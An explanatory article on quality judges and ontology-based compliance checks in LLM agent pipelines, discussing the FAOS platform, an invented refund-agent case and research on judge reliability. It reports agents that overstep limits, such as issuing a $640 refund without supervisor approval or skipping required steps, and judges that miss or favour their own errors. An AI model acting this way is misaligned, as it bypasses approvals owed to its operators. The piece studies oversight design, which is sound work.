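# Quality Judges and Ontology Compliance Checks in AI Agent Pipelines

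## Agent pipelines, quality judges and ontologies

An agent pipeline is a program that passes a request through a series of steps, some of which language models carry out. Companies use such pipelines to answer customers, issue refunds and query databases. Many end with a verification step, in which a language model scores the answer on criteria such as clarity, completeness and helpfulness before it goes out. An answer can score well on all of these and still break a rule of its domain, such as a limit on what a clerk may refund without approval. Testing for that requires a written statement of the rules, which can take the form of an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules they must satisfy.

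### Agents, pipelines and trajectories

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines an agent as a language model in a control loop. The model receives a goal, calls tools (functions that, for example, look up an order or send a payment), reads the results and continues until it decides it has finished. In the usual design, the same model chooses the strategy, picks and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough, and no component outside the loop can reject the output.

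A pipeline adds steps around that loop. LangGraph, a toolkit for building pipelines, represents them as graphs. Its documentation, LangChain's *Graph API*, describes three parts of a graph. The state is a shared record of the run so far. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return updates to it. A node may call a language model or run ordinary code. Edges determine which node runs next, and an edge can be conditional on the state. In a simple customer-service graph, one node classifies the request, a second runs the agent with its tools, and a third inspects the draft reply. A conditional edge then routes the reply to the customer or back to the agent.

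The inspecting node is a verification node, a step after the agent's reasoning that examines the output before the pipeline releases it. Two of Afoud and Wu's conditions for calling a step verification matter here. The verdict has to come from a component other than the one that produced the output, and it has to control what the rest of the program does. A separate call to the same model, with restricted input, can meet the first condition, though Afoud and Wu prefer a different model. A score that only feeds a dashboard fails the second condition.

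The pipeline's records determine what the node can inspect. The full record of a run is its trajectory, also called a transcript or trace in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The trajectory contains the tool calls, their results, the intermediate reasoning and the final reply. The guide distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, if a booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

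### Language models as judges

A language model can act as a judge that grades text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context for evaluating them, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a number, a label, a ranking, a preference between two answers or a written rationale. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical criteria. It also describes a systematic study of such judges by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, which found that capable models could evaluate at scale but with systematic biases.

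Model-based grading is useful because a good reply can take many forms. A program that looks for an exact phrase will fail a correct answer that is worded differently, and Anthropic lists this brittleness as the main weakness of grading by code. Model-based grading can handle free text and nuance, but it costs more, can give different verdicts on the same text, and needs calibration against human graders.

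A quality judge is a verification node in which a language model scores an output on criteria such as clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The definition does not cover business rules, and some rubrics explicitly exclude them. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a paper on training customer-service models, includes a rubric for "general dialogue quality" that requires an assessment "independent of the scenario's business logic". The rubric rewards replies that are short, freshly worded and factual. The exclusion is incomplete, however, because the rubric also gives zero to a reply that mentions a non-existent process or promises an out-of-scope action, such as a call from a manager, and a grader can only recognise a non-existent process if it knows which processes exist.

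### Ontologies

In computer science, an ontology is a document that sets out categories of things and rules about them. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies ontologies that describe large public databases, and gives an example with two rules: anything with a birth date is a person, and no city is a person. Suppose a user asks when Dublin was founded, and the agent looks up Dublin's birth date. The query runs without an error, but it contradicts the ontology because a city cannot have a birth date under these rules.

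A slightly larger example comes from *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The draft specifies a language for stating constraints on data, and its tutorial describes a class of persons. A person has at most one social security number, in the form 123-45-6789. A person may work for one or more companies, but the data must list each of them as a company. A person may have no other properties. This example contains the elements that the rest of the subject needs: classes (person, company), a relation between them (works for), permitted values (the format of the number) and rules that limit how these combine. A program called a validator checks every person in the data against every constraint and reports the failures.

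Ontologies for business agents also cover procedure. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes FAOS, a platform for company agents. Its ontology includes the decisions each role may authorise and approval chains, which list the roles that must approve a decision, in order and within a time limit.

Most organisations keep such rules in prose, and somebody has to translate them. *PolicyKG* (2026) presents a pipeline in which language models turn an institution's written policies into SHACL. Translating a policy means settling questions that the prose left open, because an output can only be judged compliant or non-compliant against a definite rule. Amazon's return policy, for example, accepts items in "unused condition", but it is unclear whether a coat that somebody tried on at home qualifies. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues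 (2026) built 400 return scenarios around such ambiguities and gave them to four models. All four reached the same resolution in only 4.2% of the scenarios. When the researchers supplied a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the agents' scores for policy adherence rose by 0.26 points.

### A refund agent

The following case is invented. An online shop runs a refund agent under a small ontology. Its classes are items, refunds, store credits and supervisor approvals; an item is either on regular sale or on final sale. There are three rules:

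- A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval before the agent issues it.
- The shop does not refund final-sale items.
- Store credit is not a refund.

A customer returns two chairs, bought on regular sale at $320 each, and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the chairs have arrived at the warehouse, and calls the refund tool for $640 without asking a supervisor. The tool returns a success message. The agent then thanks the customer, lists both chairs with their prices, gives the correct total, and says the money will reach the original card within five days.

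The agent broke the approval rule by skipping a step between the lookup and the payment. A quality judge would still find much to praise in its reply, which answers the request in full, gets the arithmetic right, is polite, and tells the customer what will happen next. Every sentence in the reply is true. The final-sale rule does not apply to the chairs, and the money went to a card rather than to store credit.

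Rules like these are common in commercial software. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, shows a rule for a refund tool written in the Cedar policy language. The stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500. A refund of exactly $500 therefore meets the requirement but fails the coded rule, which shows that a rule can be formalized incorrectly. Checking for prior approval requires more information than the current request contains. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that consult the session history, for instance to require an approval before an action.

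The trajectory of the $640 refund contains no approval, and what that means depends on whether the check uses an open-world or a closed-world reading. An open-world reading treats a missing fact as unknown, so the supervisor may have agreed by telephone. A closed-world reading treats it as false, so the refund counts as unapproved. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for ontologies, follows the open-world reading, which suits drawing inferences from incomplete data. Orzechowski and colleagues use the closed-world reading for their checks. The approval rule needs it too, because a missing approval could never count as a violation under the open-world reading.

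### Quality and compliance as separate properties

Output quality is how well an output meets criteria such as clarity, completeness and helpfulness. An output is ontologically compliant if its terms, values, actions and claims all satisfy the ontology's rules. A violation is a breach of one stated rule by the output or the steps that produced it. Quality comes in degrees, and a warm tone can partly make up for a missing detail, but a single violation makes an output non-compliant.

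All four combinations can occur in the invented shop.

| | The agent satisfies every rule | The agent breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reply** | It refunds a $120 lamp and explains clearly when the money will arrive. | It refunds $640 without approval and sends a clear, polite and correct reply. |
| **Poor reply** | It declines to refund a final-sale coat, in one curt line that gives no reason. | It issues store credit, calls this a refund and ignores the customer's question about postage. |

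A pipeline that used quality as a stand-in for compliance would mistakenly release the $640 reply and might mistakenly send the refusal about the coat back for revision. The agent could then grant the refund in an attempt to improve the reply.

The separation also appears in measurements. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers under written policies. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 kept an appropriate tone in every run and answered every direct question, or explained why it had not, in 98% of runs, but it complied with the policy in 50%. Borkakoty and colleagues' scoring scheme also allows for the opposite case. It separately measures whether a resolution fits the customer's request, because a resolution can be "nominally permitted by policy" and still not fit.

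Neither property is the same as finishing the task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of agent trajectories, describes runs that ended in the correct state although the agent had skipped a required step. In some of them, the agent added up prices in its own text instead of calling a calculator as instructed, which was a violation even if the total was correct.

Tuan and Sanyal define compliance for a response, with four conditions: the ontology defines all the domain terms in it, the figures fall within the defined ranges, any reference to a workflow follows the defined handoffs, and any regulatory claim cites a framework that the ontology lists. Taken literally, these conditions would allow the $640 reply because it mentions no workflow. To catch the missing approval, the definition has to cover the agent's actions as well.

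Including actions also raises a timing problem. By the time the verification node checks the draft reply, the refund tool has already paid out, and withholding the reply does not recover the money. AWS's December 2025 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, reflects this by presenting two separate services. One samples live conversations and scores them for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The other intercepts tool calls before they run and permits or refuses them under stated rules. The sample rule allows refunds only below $200, and only by users with the refund agent role.

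### What is checked, and with what

A compliance check is a verification node that tests an output against stated rules one by one. It can use code, a logical reasoner (a program that derives what follows from an ontology) or a language model. Cao and colleagues recommend code for constraints with a definite answer and a model for those that depend on meaning. In their experiments, GPT-5 was given the policy and the whole transcript and judged both tone and policy compliance, so the two scores differ in the question the judge was asked.

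Code can measure some aspects of quality directly from the log. Cao and colleagues use it this way to compute the average length of an agent's messages and the number of turns the customer needs.

Anthropic's guide contains an illustrative evaluation for a refund agent that combines quality and compliance checks, using both a language model and code. The model grades quality by judging whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. It also grades whether the reply rests on the policy text that the agent looked up, which is closer to compliance. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund did not exceed $100. An auditor who knows only that such a set-up includes a "model-based grader" still has to read each criterion to find out which rules, if any, the grader covers. The auditor can then consider whether the checking method suits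 each rule. Comparing $640 with $500 takes one line of code, but deciding whether a sympathetic message amounts to promising a refund requires a language model or a person to read it.

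## The quality judge in the FAOS platform

The verification node in FAOS, the platform for company agents, checks the quality of outputs but not whether they comply with the ontology. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Tuan and Sanyal list a quality judge that assesses output quality "though not ontological compliance". The platform has ontologies for 22 industries and more than 650 agents, so there are plenty of written rules to check against. Tuan developed the platform, its ontologies and the infrastructure for the paper's experiment, so the remark about the judge is well informed, but the results in favour of the ontology also come from the person who built it.

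### The path of a request

A request to FAOS passes through nine LangGraph nodes. The first four classify the request, route it, break it into parts and write a plan. The fifth executes parts of the plan in parallel, and the sixth, a specialist executor, has text from the ontology in its prompt. The quality judge is the seventh node, followed by a response aggregator and an escalation handler. FAOS escalates to a supervising agent or a person when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold.

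A compliance check added at the judge's position would run before the aggregator assembles the reply. Suppose the invented shop ran on such a graph, and two specialists each refunded one of the $320 chairs. Each refund is below the $500 limit, and the $640 total first appears in the aggregator's reply. To catch this, the check would need the running total for the whole request, or another check would have to run after the aggregator.

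The ontology text in the specialist's prompt has three layers. The role layer describes how a person in the job decides and communicates, which figures matter to the job and what that person may approve. The domain layer contains the industry's terms, its metrics with their healthy ranges, and the regulations that apply. The interaction layer contains handoffs between roles, approval chains and escalation paths. FAOS turns all three layers into prose with a default budget of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the text exceeds the budget, FAOS gives the role layer the highest priority and the interaction layer the lowest. Approval chains are therefore among the first things that may be cut, unless the role layer repeats them as limits on the agent's authority.

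### Inputs, process and outputs

Tuan and Sanyal distinguish three points at which an ontology can constrain an agent. On the input side, FAOS puts ontology text into the prompt and uses the ontology's hierarchy of industries to select tools. A tool labeled with the exact industry gets the full score for domain relevance, and one labeled with the parent category gets half. FAOS also sets a minimum quality for tools, which is higher in regulated industries, and a tool that serves two industries must meet the stricter minimum. These minimums apply to the quality of a tool and do not limit what an agent does with it. A well-made refund tool would pass, and an agent could still use it to pay out $640 without approval.

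The process-side mechanisms act while the agent is working. Autonomy gates stop sensitive operations until a person authorises them, and a matrix of risk classes determines which operations count as sensitive. The paper also puts the quality judge and the escalation mechanism in this group. FAOS has no output-side mechanism that uses the ontology to test what the model has written. The paper proposes one, the OntologyValidator, which would apply the paper's four conditions for compliance.

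The paper also ranks systems on a scale of six levels, by how much the ontology does in them.

| Level | Name | Role of the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ungrounded | None |
| 1 | Context-injected | Supplies text for the prompt |
| 2 | Discovery-constrained | Filters the available tools |
| 3 | Process-gated | Enforces approval gates and escalation during the run |
| 4 | Output-validated | Validates and constrains outputs after generation |
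| 5 | Closed-loop | Does all of this and grows from the agents' experience |

The authors place FAOS at levels 2 to 3. They count the quality judge towards level 3, although they say it does not test compliance. The autonomy gates fit that level's definition much better. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a platform's level whether its verification node uses the ontology at all.

The paper's central claim is that company systems constrain a model's input but do not check its output against the same definitions. An agent can receive perfect context and still produce an output that violates it. The reasoning is sound, since a rule in the prompt may make a violation less likely but cannot detect one. However, the paper bases this claim about the whole industry on an analysis of one platform, which it acknowledges as a limitation. The AWS service that intercepts tool calls and tests them against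 written rules is an exception, at least if a tool call counts as an output, so the claim is more convincing for the text of replies than for actions.

### Governance at the judge's step

The paper's account of the nine nodes seems to contradict the remark about the judge. It describes governance constraints as "enforced at step 7", which is the quality judge, and throughout the run by the autonomy gates.

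The two statements may conflict, depending on what "governance" means. The paper uses the word for the regulations in the domain layer, the minimum quality of tools, and the platform module that handles autonomy gates, costs and approval workflows. If the passage refers to the platform module, the statements are compatible, because the judge gives a reply a low score and the platform then holds it back or escalates it. If it refers to regulations, the judge would do part of the work that the paper assigns to the unbuilt validator.

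The operational reading is more plausible because the paper's conclusion lists the quality judge as an existing mechanism and output validation as a proposal. Only the judge's prompt and code could show which reading is correct, and the paper includes neither. Without them, the phrase "enforced at step 7" is weak evidence that FAOS tests any particular rule at that step.

### The experiment

Tuan and Sanyal tested what the ontology contributes with 50 tasks, ten from each of five industries: fintech, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. The tasks were in English and covered terminology, the interpretation of metrics, regulation and the perspective of a given role, with one task per industry that combined these. Each task ran under four conditions:

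- The model received no domain context.
- The model received eight paragraphs of plain text from the documents behind the ontology, about 2,000 tokens in all.
- The model received the structured ontology in its three layers, at 2,800 to 3,200 tokens.
- The model received the same structured ontology, and a quality judge then scored the reply and flagged it for escalation if the score was too low.

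With three repetitions, this made 600 runs per model. The authors used Claude Sonnet 4 as the primary model and repeated all the runs with Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B, for a total of 1,800.

Four metrics, each between 0 and 1, measured the replies. Terminological fidelity is the share of domain terms in a reply that match the ontology's definitions. Metric accuracy is the share of cited figures that fall within the ontology's ranges. Regulatory compliance is the share of cited regulatory frameworks that the ontology lists for the industry. Role consistency is the average of three scores, one each for the role's way of deciding, its key figures and its style.

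The "regulatory compliance" formula measures less than its name suggests. A reply could cite the right regulation, recommend a step that breaches it, and still score 1. Leaving out a relevant framework does not lower the score, because the formula divides by the number of frameworks that the reply cites. Under the metric accuracy formula, an accurate report that a company's figure lies outside the healthy range would count as an error. The scoring model used rubrics and may have been stricter or more sensible than the formulas. But none of the four metrics covers what an agent does with its tools, so the experiment contains no equivalent of the unapproved refund.

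The table gives the mean scores for the primary model.

| Industry | No context | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

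Domain context clearly helped, but the structured ontology did no better on average than plain text with the same content. For the primary model, the two conditions did not differ significantly on any metric. Across all three models, the ontology did significantly better only on Gemma's role consistency. The authors point out that their plain text was unusually well organised because they selected it from the ontology's own source documents.

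The gains also varied by metric. Compared with no context, the ontology significantly improved metric accuracy and role consistency in all three models, but it significantly improved regulatory compliance only in Qwen. Each comparison used 15 tasks, so the tests could have missed a real effect. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model will reliably apply the regulations in its prompt, which supports the authors' case for checking outputs.

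### Why the judge made no measurable difference

The quality judge did not significantly improve any metric. After correction for multiple comparisons, every p-value was above .07. The experiment could not have shown an improvement, because the judge only flagged weak replies and the scorer graded them unchanged along with the rest. Tuan and Sanyal kept the judge from changing replies so that the comparison between conditions would be fair. Even a judge that caught every violation would have had no effect on the scores, so the result is not evidence that quality judges fail to improve compliance.

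The differences between the last two columns of the table should therefore reflect variation from run to run. The primary model ran at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in its wording, and each condition had its own runs, so comparing the two ontology conditions gives a useful measure of noise. The fintech mean rose by 0.08 with no change to the replies that could explain it, and the insurance mean fell by 0.02.

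The noise could be much larger on single tasks. One fintech task concerned the compliance levels of PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards. The regulatory score was 1.00 without context, 0.42 with the ontology, and 0.89 with the ontology and the judge. The paper cites the fall from 1.00 to 0.42 as an example of the ontology displacing the model's existing knowledge. But the 0.89 came from the same kind of prompt as the 0.42, and the two ontology conditions average about 0.65. Some of the fall may be real, but three repetitions are too few to establish its size.

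Other examples of displacement are more consistent. On a task about the combined ratio (an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums), the terminology score fell from 0.81 without context to 0.50 with the ontology and 0.51 with the ontology and the judge. The drop appears in both sets of runs. This fits the paper's broader finding that the ontology helps most where the model's existing knowledge is weakest. The average gain was 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with 0.12 in the three English-language industries.

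A more informative test of the judge would have compared its flags with the scores. The condition with the judge produced 150 replies per model, which the scorer graded for terms, figures, regulations and role. The paper could therefore have reported a catch rate, the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct replies that it flags, but it reports neither. It recommends that future work measure the judge by its escalation rate and by whether users complete their tasks afterwards. Those measures would show whether escalation is useful, but a high escalation rate could come entirely from clumsy replies that break no rule.

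### Who scored the compliance metrics

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 at a temperature of 0, also produced the compliance scores. It graded every reply, including its own, against reference answers and a rubric. The reference answers came from the FAOS ontology documents, which had also supplied the plain text and the structured context. The scores therefore measure agreement with the ontology. If the ontology misstated a regulation, a reply that copied the mistake would get credit for it.

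No human expert checked the grades. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge this and cite work in other fields where experts and model judges agreed in only 64% to 68% of cases. They estimate that a 35% disagreement rate would shrink the gain in metric accuracy from 0.37 to about 0.24. The estimate does not address whether the scorer favoured replies that echoed the ontology's wording, which would inflate the scores of every condition with domain context.

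This scoring is a rough compliance check, since the model received reference answers and a question about regulation. FAOS used it for research, after the runs had ended. A similar check in the live pipeline would need reference material for requests that have no prewritten answer.

### Later work on the platform

Tuan and Sanyal leave building and evaluating the OntologyValidator to future work. Their June 2026 companion paper tested the ontology for a different purpose, writing test scenarios for an agent before a company deploys it. Language models wrote the scenarios from four kinds of prompt. The first gave only the agent's role and industry, the second crossed five user personas with six scenario types, the third added excerpts from the ontology as plain text, and the fourth added the structured ontology with 30% of its regulatory constraints held back. Each model wrote 60 test suites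 of 30 scenarios.

The authors checked the suites against 125 legal requirements from primary sources. When Claude wrote the suites, those based on the structured ontology had scenarios for 48% of the requirements on average, compared with 45% for plain text, 41% for role and industry alone, and 33% for personas. Only the ontology's advantage over personas was statistically significant.

A second part of the study is more relevant to catching violations. The researchers planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a limit of 30 days for a class of overdue loans where the correct limit was 10. They then ran the scenarios and had a language model judge whether each agent's reply revealed the fault. Claude's ontology-based suites exposed 40% of the faults and its plain-text suites 57%, but the study found no reliable difference between the methods, and the low figure for the ontology-based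 suites did not recur with the other two models. A missed fault is also hard to interpret, because the scenario may never have triggered it or the judging model may have failed to detect it.

The companion paper proposes a certificate that approves an agent for deployment if it passes at least 95% of its scenarios. No agent in the study reached that threshold, and the gate that would block deployment exists only as a design. An approved agent could still fail one scenario in twenty, so its outputs would still need individual checks.

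A later paper, *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026), uses a working "ontology-compliance score" to compare a locally run Qwen model with GPT-5 on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks. Ordinary code computes the score and gives the same result each time. Half of the score depends on whether the reply mentions at least one target term from the ontology. The other half is the share of cited figures that fall within their healthy ranges, and a reply that cites no figures gets full credit for this half.

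The 40 tasks had no ranges, so every reply automatically received the second half of the score. Even a failed or empty reply got 0.5. Both models mentioned a target term in 36 tasks, for a mean of 0.95. Tuan then scored each question as if it were its own answer. The copied questions contained a target term in 26 of the 40 tasks, including all ten on insurance, for a mean of 0.825. The $640 reply would get full marks because it contains the word "refund".

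Tuan, who discloses a commercial interest in the platform, presents this result as a warning about the score. The program did not measure correct use of terms, accuracy of figures or regulatory compliance. The score was used only to compare models offline, not to check live replies, and the paper reports no working OntologyValidator.

The same paper gives a practical reason to ask about permission and evidence separately. In a healthcare case, Qwen's verdicts on whether an action was permitted were split evenly when the wording combined two questions, whether the rules permit the action in principle and whether the evidence for it is complete. After Tuan separated them, the verdicts on permission became unanimous. Tuan considers the mixed wording a plausible cause of the split but has not confirmed this in an independent study. For the refund agent, the two questions would be whether the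 shop allows a $640 refund on these chairs (it does) and whether the file contains a supervisor's approval (it does not). A judge that has to give a single verdict on both could reasonably answer yes or no.

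## Setting up a quality judge

Anyone setting up a quality judge must decide what it reads, what it scores and what its score controls. Tuan and Sanyal publish few of these settings for FAOS, but Afoud and Wu describe theirs in detail. Their system, VReAct, answers questions that each take four lookups in a set of paragraphs. A plan judge checks the list of steps before the agent carries it out, and an answer judge checks results against the evidence. Both see only material that has passed simple checks in code. The pilot used five questions and one small model, so it serves more as an illustration of the design than as a test.

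### What the judge reads

At a minimum, a judge reads the request and the draft reply, which takes little compute and is enough to assess tone and clarity. VReAct gives each judge the inputs its check requires. The plan judge checks whether the steps would answer the question if each one succeeded, so it needs only the question and the plan. The answer judge checks whether the evidence entails the answer, so it also needs the retrieved text. In the full design, which the pilot does not implement, no judge reads the transcript. Without the transcript, a judge could not detect a missing approval in the refund agent's run.

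Extra material can also do harm. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks using an evidence header, a library of domain rules and a set of principles for writing checks. On τ²-bench, the system with the header and rules but without the principles wrote worse verifiers than a plain coding harness, because it added checks that rejected correct solutions. A judge with a whole ontology in its prompt could make the same mistake, although the parallel is loose because Veritas writes verifiers rather than prompting a judge.

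If several judges score the same conversation, they should work from the same facts. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends a single versioned store for all the evidence. Otherwise one judge might apply last month's refund limit and another this month's.

### The criteria

A good criterion tests one thing that the judge can decide from what it reads. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether an agent's output meets a stated requirement. The dataset leaves out criteria that depended on subjective preference or missing information, or that combined several conditions. A quality rubric must keep some subjective criteria, such as tone, but it can split a question such as "Is the reply helpful and within policy?" into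 two.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that verifiers often focus on the most prominent part of a compound question. For coding runs, it splits correctness into three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%. This modest gain is measured against single narrow criteria, so it does not show how much better the split is than one broad question.

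### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judging one criterion per call with judging the whole rubric in one call. Three lower-priced models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, used both methods on nine sets of texts with human judgments. The two methods' accuracy was within five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a significant difference. Two of those four favored the whole rubric by about six points each, both on essays by language learners. The other two favored separate calls, by 4.5 and 5.3 points.

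Using a separate call for each criterion took 4.9 times as many requests as judging all the criteria together, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with the OpenAI and Google judges. Rao and Callison-Burch think the main reason is that a judge writes a similar amount about each criterion either way.

These texts were mostly short, and length seems to matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues tested six models on coding trajectories that averaged 49,400 tokens. Every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Separate calls are therefore safer for a judge that reads a long trajectory, but a judge that reads only a short reply can usually apply the whole rubric in one call.

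The halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others, is another reason to separate the calls. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve models that scored essays and found an average residual correlation of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Whether the judges showed more halo than human raters depended on the calibration. A polished reply from the refund agent could earn a better score for following the rules. Separate calls reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the judge still reads the polished text.

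### Reasoning before the verdict

Longer reasoning appears to add little accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort from medium to high, each judge's overall accuracy changed by at most half a point, while costs rose by 25% to 108%. They did not test any language-model judge without reasoning, so the result does not show that a judge can do without it.

They tested two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each was significantly less accurate than the standard language-model judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

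A written reason is useful even if it does not improve accuracy, because it gives an auditor something to check and helps an agent correct its work, which a bare score does not. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, requires its judge to return a finding for each rule, with the rule's identifier, a pass or fail, a severity, the supporting evidence and a reference to the event in the trajectory. An auditor can then look up the event to check the finding.

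### The judge's model

The cheapest option is to use the agent's own model as the judge. VReAct's pilot did this, and Afoud and Wu attribute the judges' weak results to that choice, since a model checking its own work has the same weaknesses that caused the error. They propose using a stronger model as the judge. The extra cost would be moderate, because a judge makes one or two calls per subtask, while the agent makes seven to thirteen.

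Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents check themselves. They studied ten agents that work through a command line, found the first complete solution in each run, and graded it with the benchmark's official evaluator. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check:

- The agents checked their solution in 99.53% of runs.
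- They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions.
- When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When a check reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

The last figure depends on how often the first solution is right. If an agent's first solutions were right nine times in ten, a pass would be correct about 95% of the time at the same detection rates. The detection rate is more useful to a builder. These agents missed nearly four in ten of their own errors, although they could run tests and inspect files. The study did not compare them with a separate judge, so it does not show how much one would add.

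Evidence on whether models favor their own work is mixed. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing who had written them. On average, they preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on tasks with instructions that a program could check. It found no detectable preference when the models considered corrections to their drafts, but could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favored their own work and nine disfavored it, and another in which judges favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Using a judge from a different family than the model being judged is a sensible precaution,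 particularly for loose criteria such as helpfulness.

However, using a different vendor does not guarantee different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the errors one decision model was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models did much the same. Peng and colleagues found much less overlap among three leading models, 16% to 21%, but they counted all errors, not just the confident ones. A second judge may therefore catch some mistakes but still accept a plausible one. Asking the same judge several times helps with random variation, and three to five votes gave most of the benefit, but this cannot fix an error the judge makes every time.

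### Where the threshold lies

A judge may give much lower scores than a person would. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all three language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The gap was largest on the learner essays, where people gave level 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases and no language model did so in more than 4.2%. A team that chose a threshold of 4.0 based on its staff's scores and applied it to such a judge would reject nearly everything.

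The threshold should be based on the judge's own scores for outputs that people have already accepted or rejected, so the builder can see how many bad outputs each possible threshold catches and how many good ones it blocks. A new model or prompt requires a new threshold. Telling the judge to be strict is no substitute. On coding trajectories, a strict prompt improved one of Peng and colleagues' judges by 11.8 points and made another 9.2 points worse.

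### Retry, escalation or block

A retry works when the judge can name a fault that the agent can fix. Retries did not help VReAct, whose plan judge rejected every plan in all five runs, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. Rewriting could not satisfy this objection because no plan can guarantee what a search will return. VReAct then worked without a plan, which happened to help because unplanned runs succeeded far more often in the pilot. However, by rejecting every plan, the judge did not distinguish good plans from bad ones.

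In the logged runs, the code checks made 24 rejections, 8 of which led to a correction. The judges made 3 rejections, and the only one that led to a correction was of an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line code check for this fault, and they recommend writing a code check, where possible, for any fault that a judge catches repeatedly.

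Agents often fail to correct an output even when the objection to it is right. Luo and colleagues' agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they had detected, with rates for individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%. The pipeline should therefore judge each new output and limit the number of attempts. VReAct is designed to return an abstention naming the failed stage when it reaches its limit.

Escalation is the better choice when the remedy needs authority that the agent lacks. A supervisor, unlike the agent, can approve the $640 refund or try to reverse it. A full retry could call the refund tool again and pay the customer twice. If a run has already changed something outside the pipeline, a retry should only reword the reply. A block is the safe default when nobody is available to decide, though the customer then waits for an answer.

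### Four ways a violation gets past the judge

A violation can still reach the customer in four ways:

- None of the judge's criteria covers the rule.
- The evidence of the violation is outside the judge's view.
- The judge sees the evidence and misjudges it.
- The judge gives a failing score, but good scores on other criteria outweigh it.

Missing evidence is a problem with the judge's inputs, and misjudgment is a problem with its reliability. A builder can find uncovered rules and outweighed scores by inspecting the rubric and the code that uses it, because both problems come from their design.

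### A rule that no criterion covers

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's judge gave a pass or fail on each of three criteria (intent, brand voice and personalization) and could also write a note about a suspected bug. Human reviewers read the transcripts and confirmed 30 recurring kinds of fault. Half were in areas that no criterion covered, such as keeping track of the cart, asking for confirmation before placing an order, and handling allergies.

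The judge often detected such faults anyway. It wrote a bug note in 125 of 220 test conversations, and 114 of the notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. It recorded 113 of those 114 problems under brand voice. In one conversation, a customer with items in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed this under brand voice too.

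None of the 220 conversations failed the release check. The check covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed assertions, and did not use the judge's scores. A dashboard based on it would have shown a failure rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no statistical correction can recover the true rate from a check that never reports a failure.

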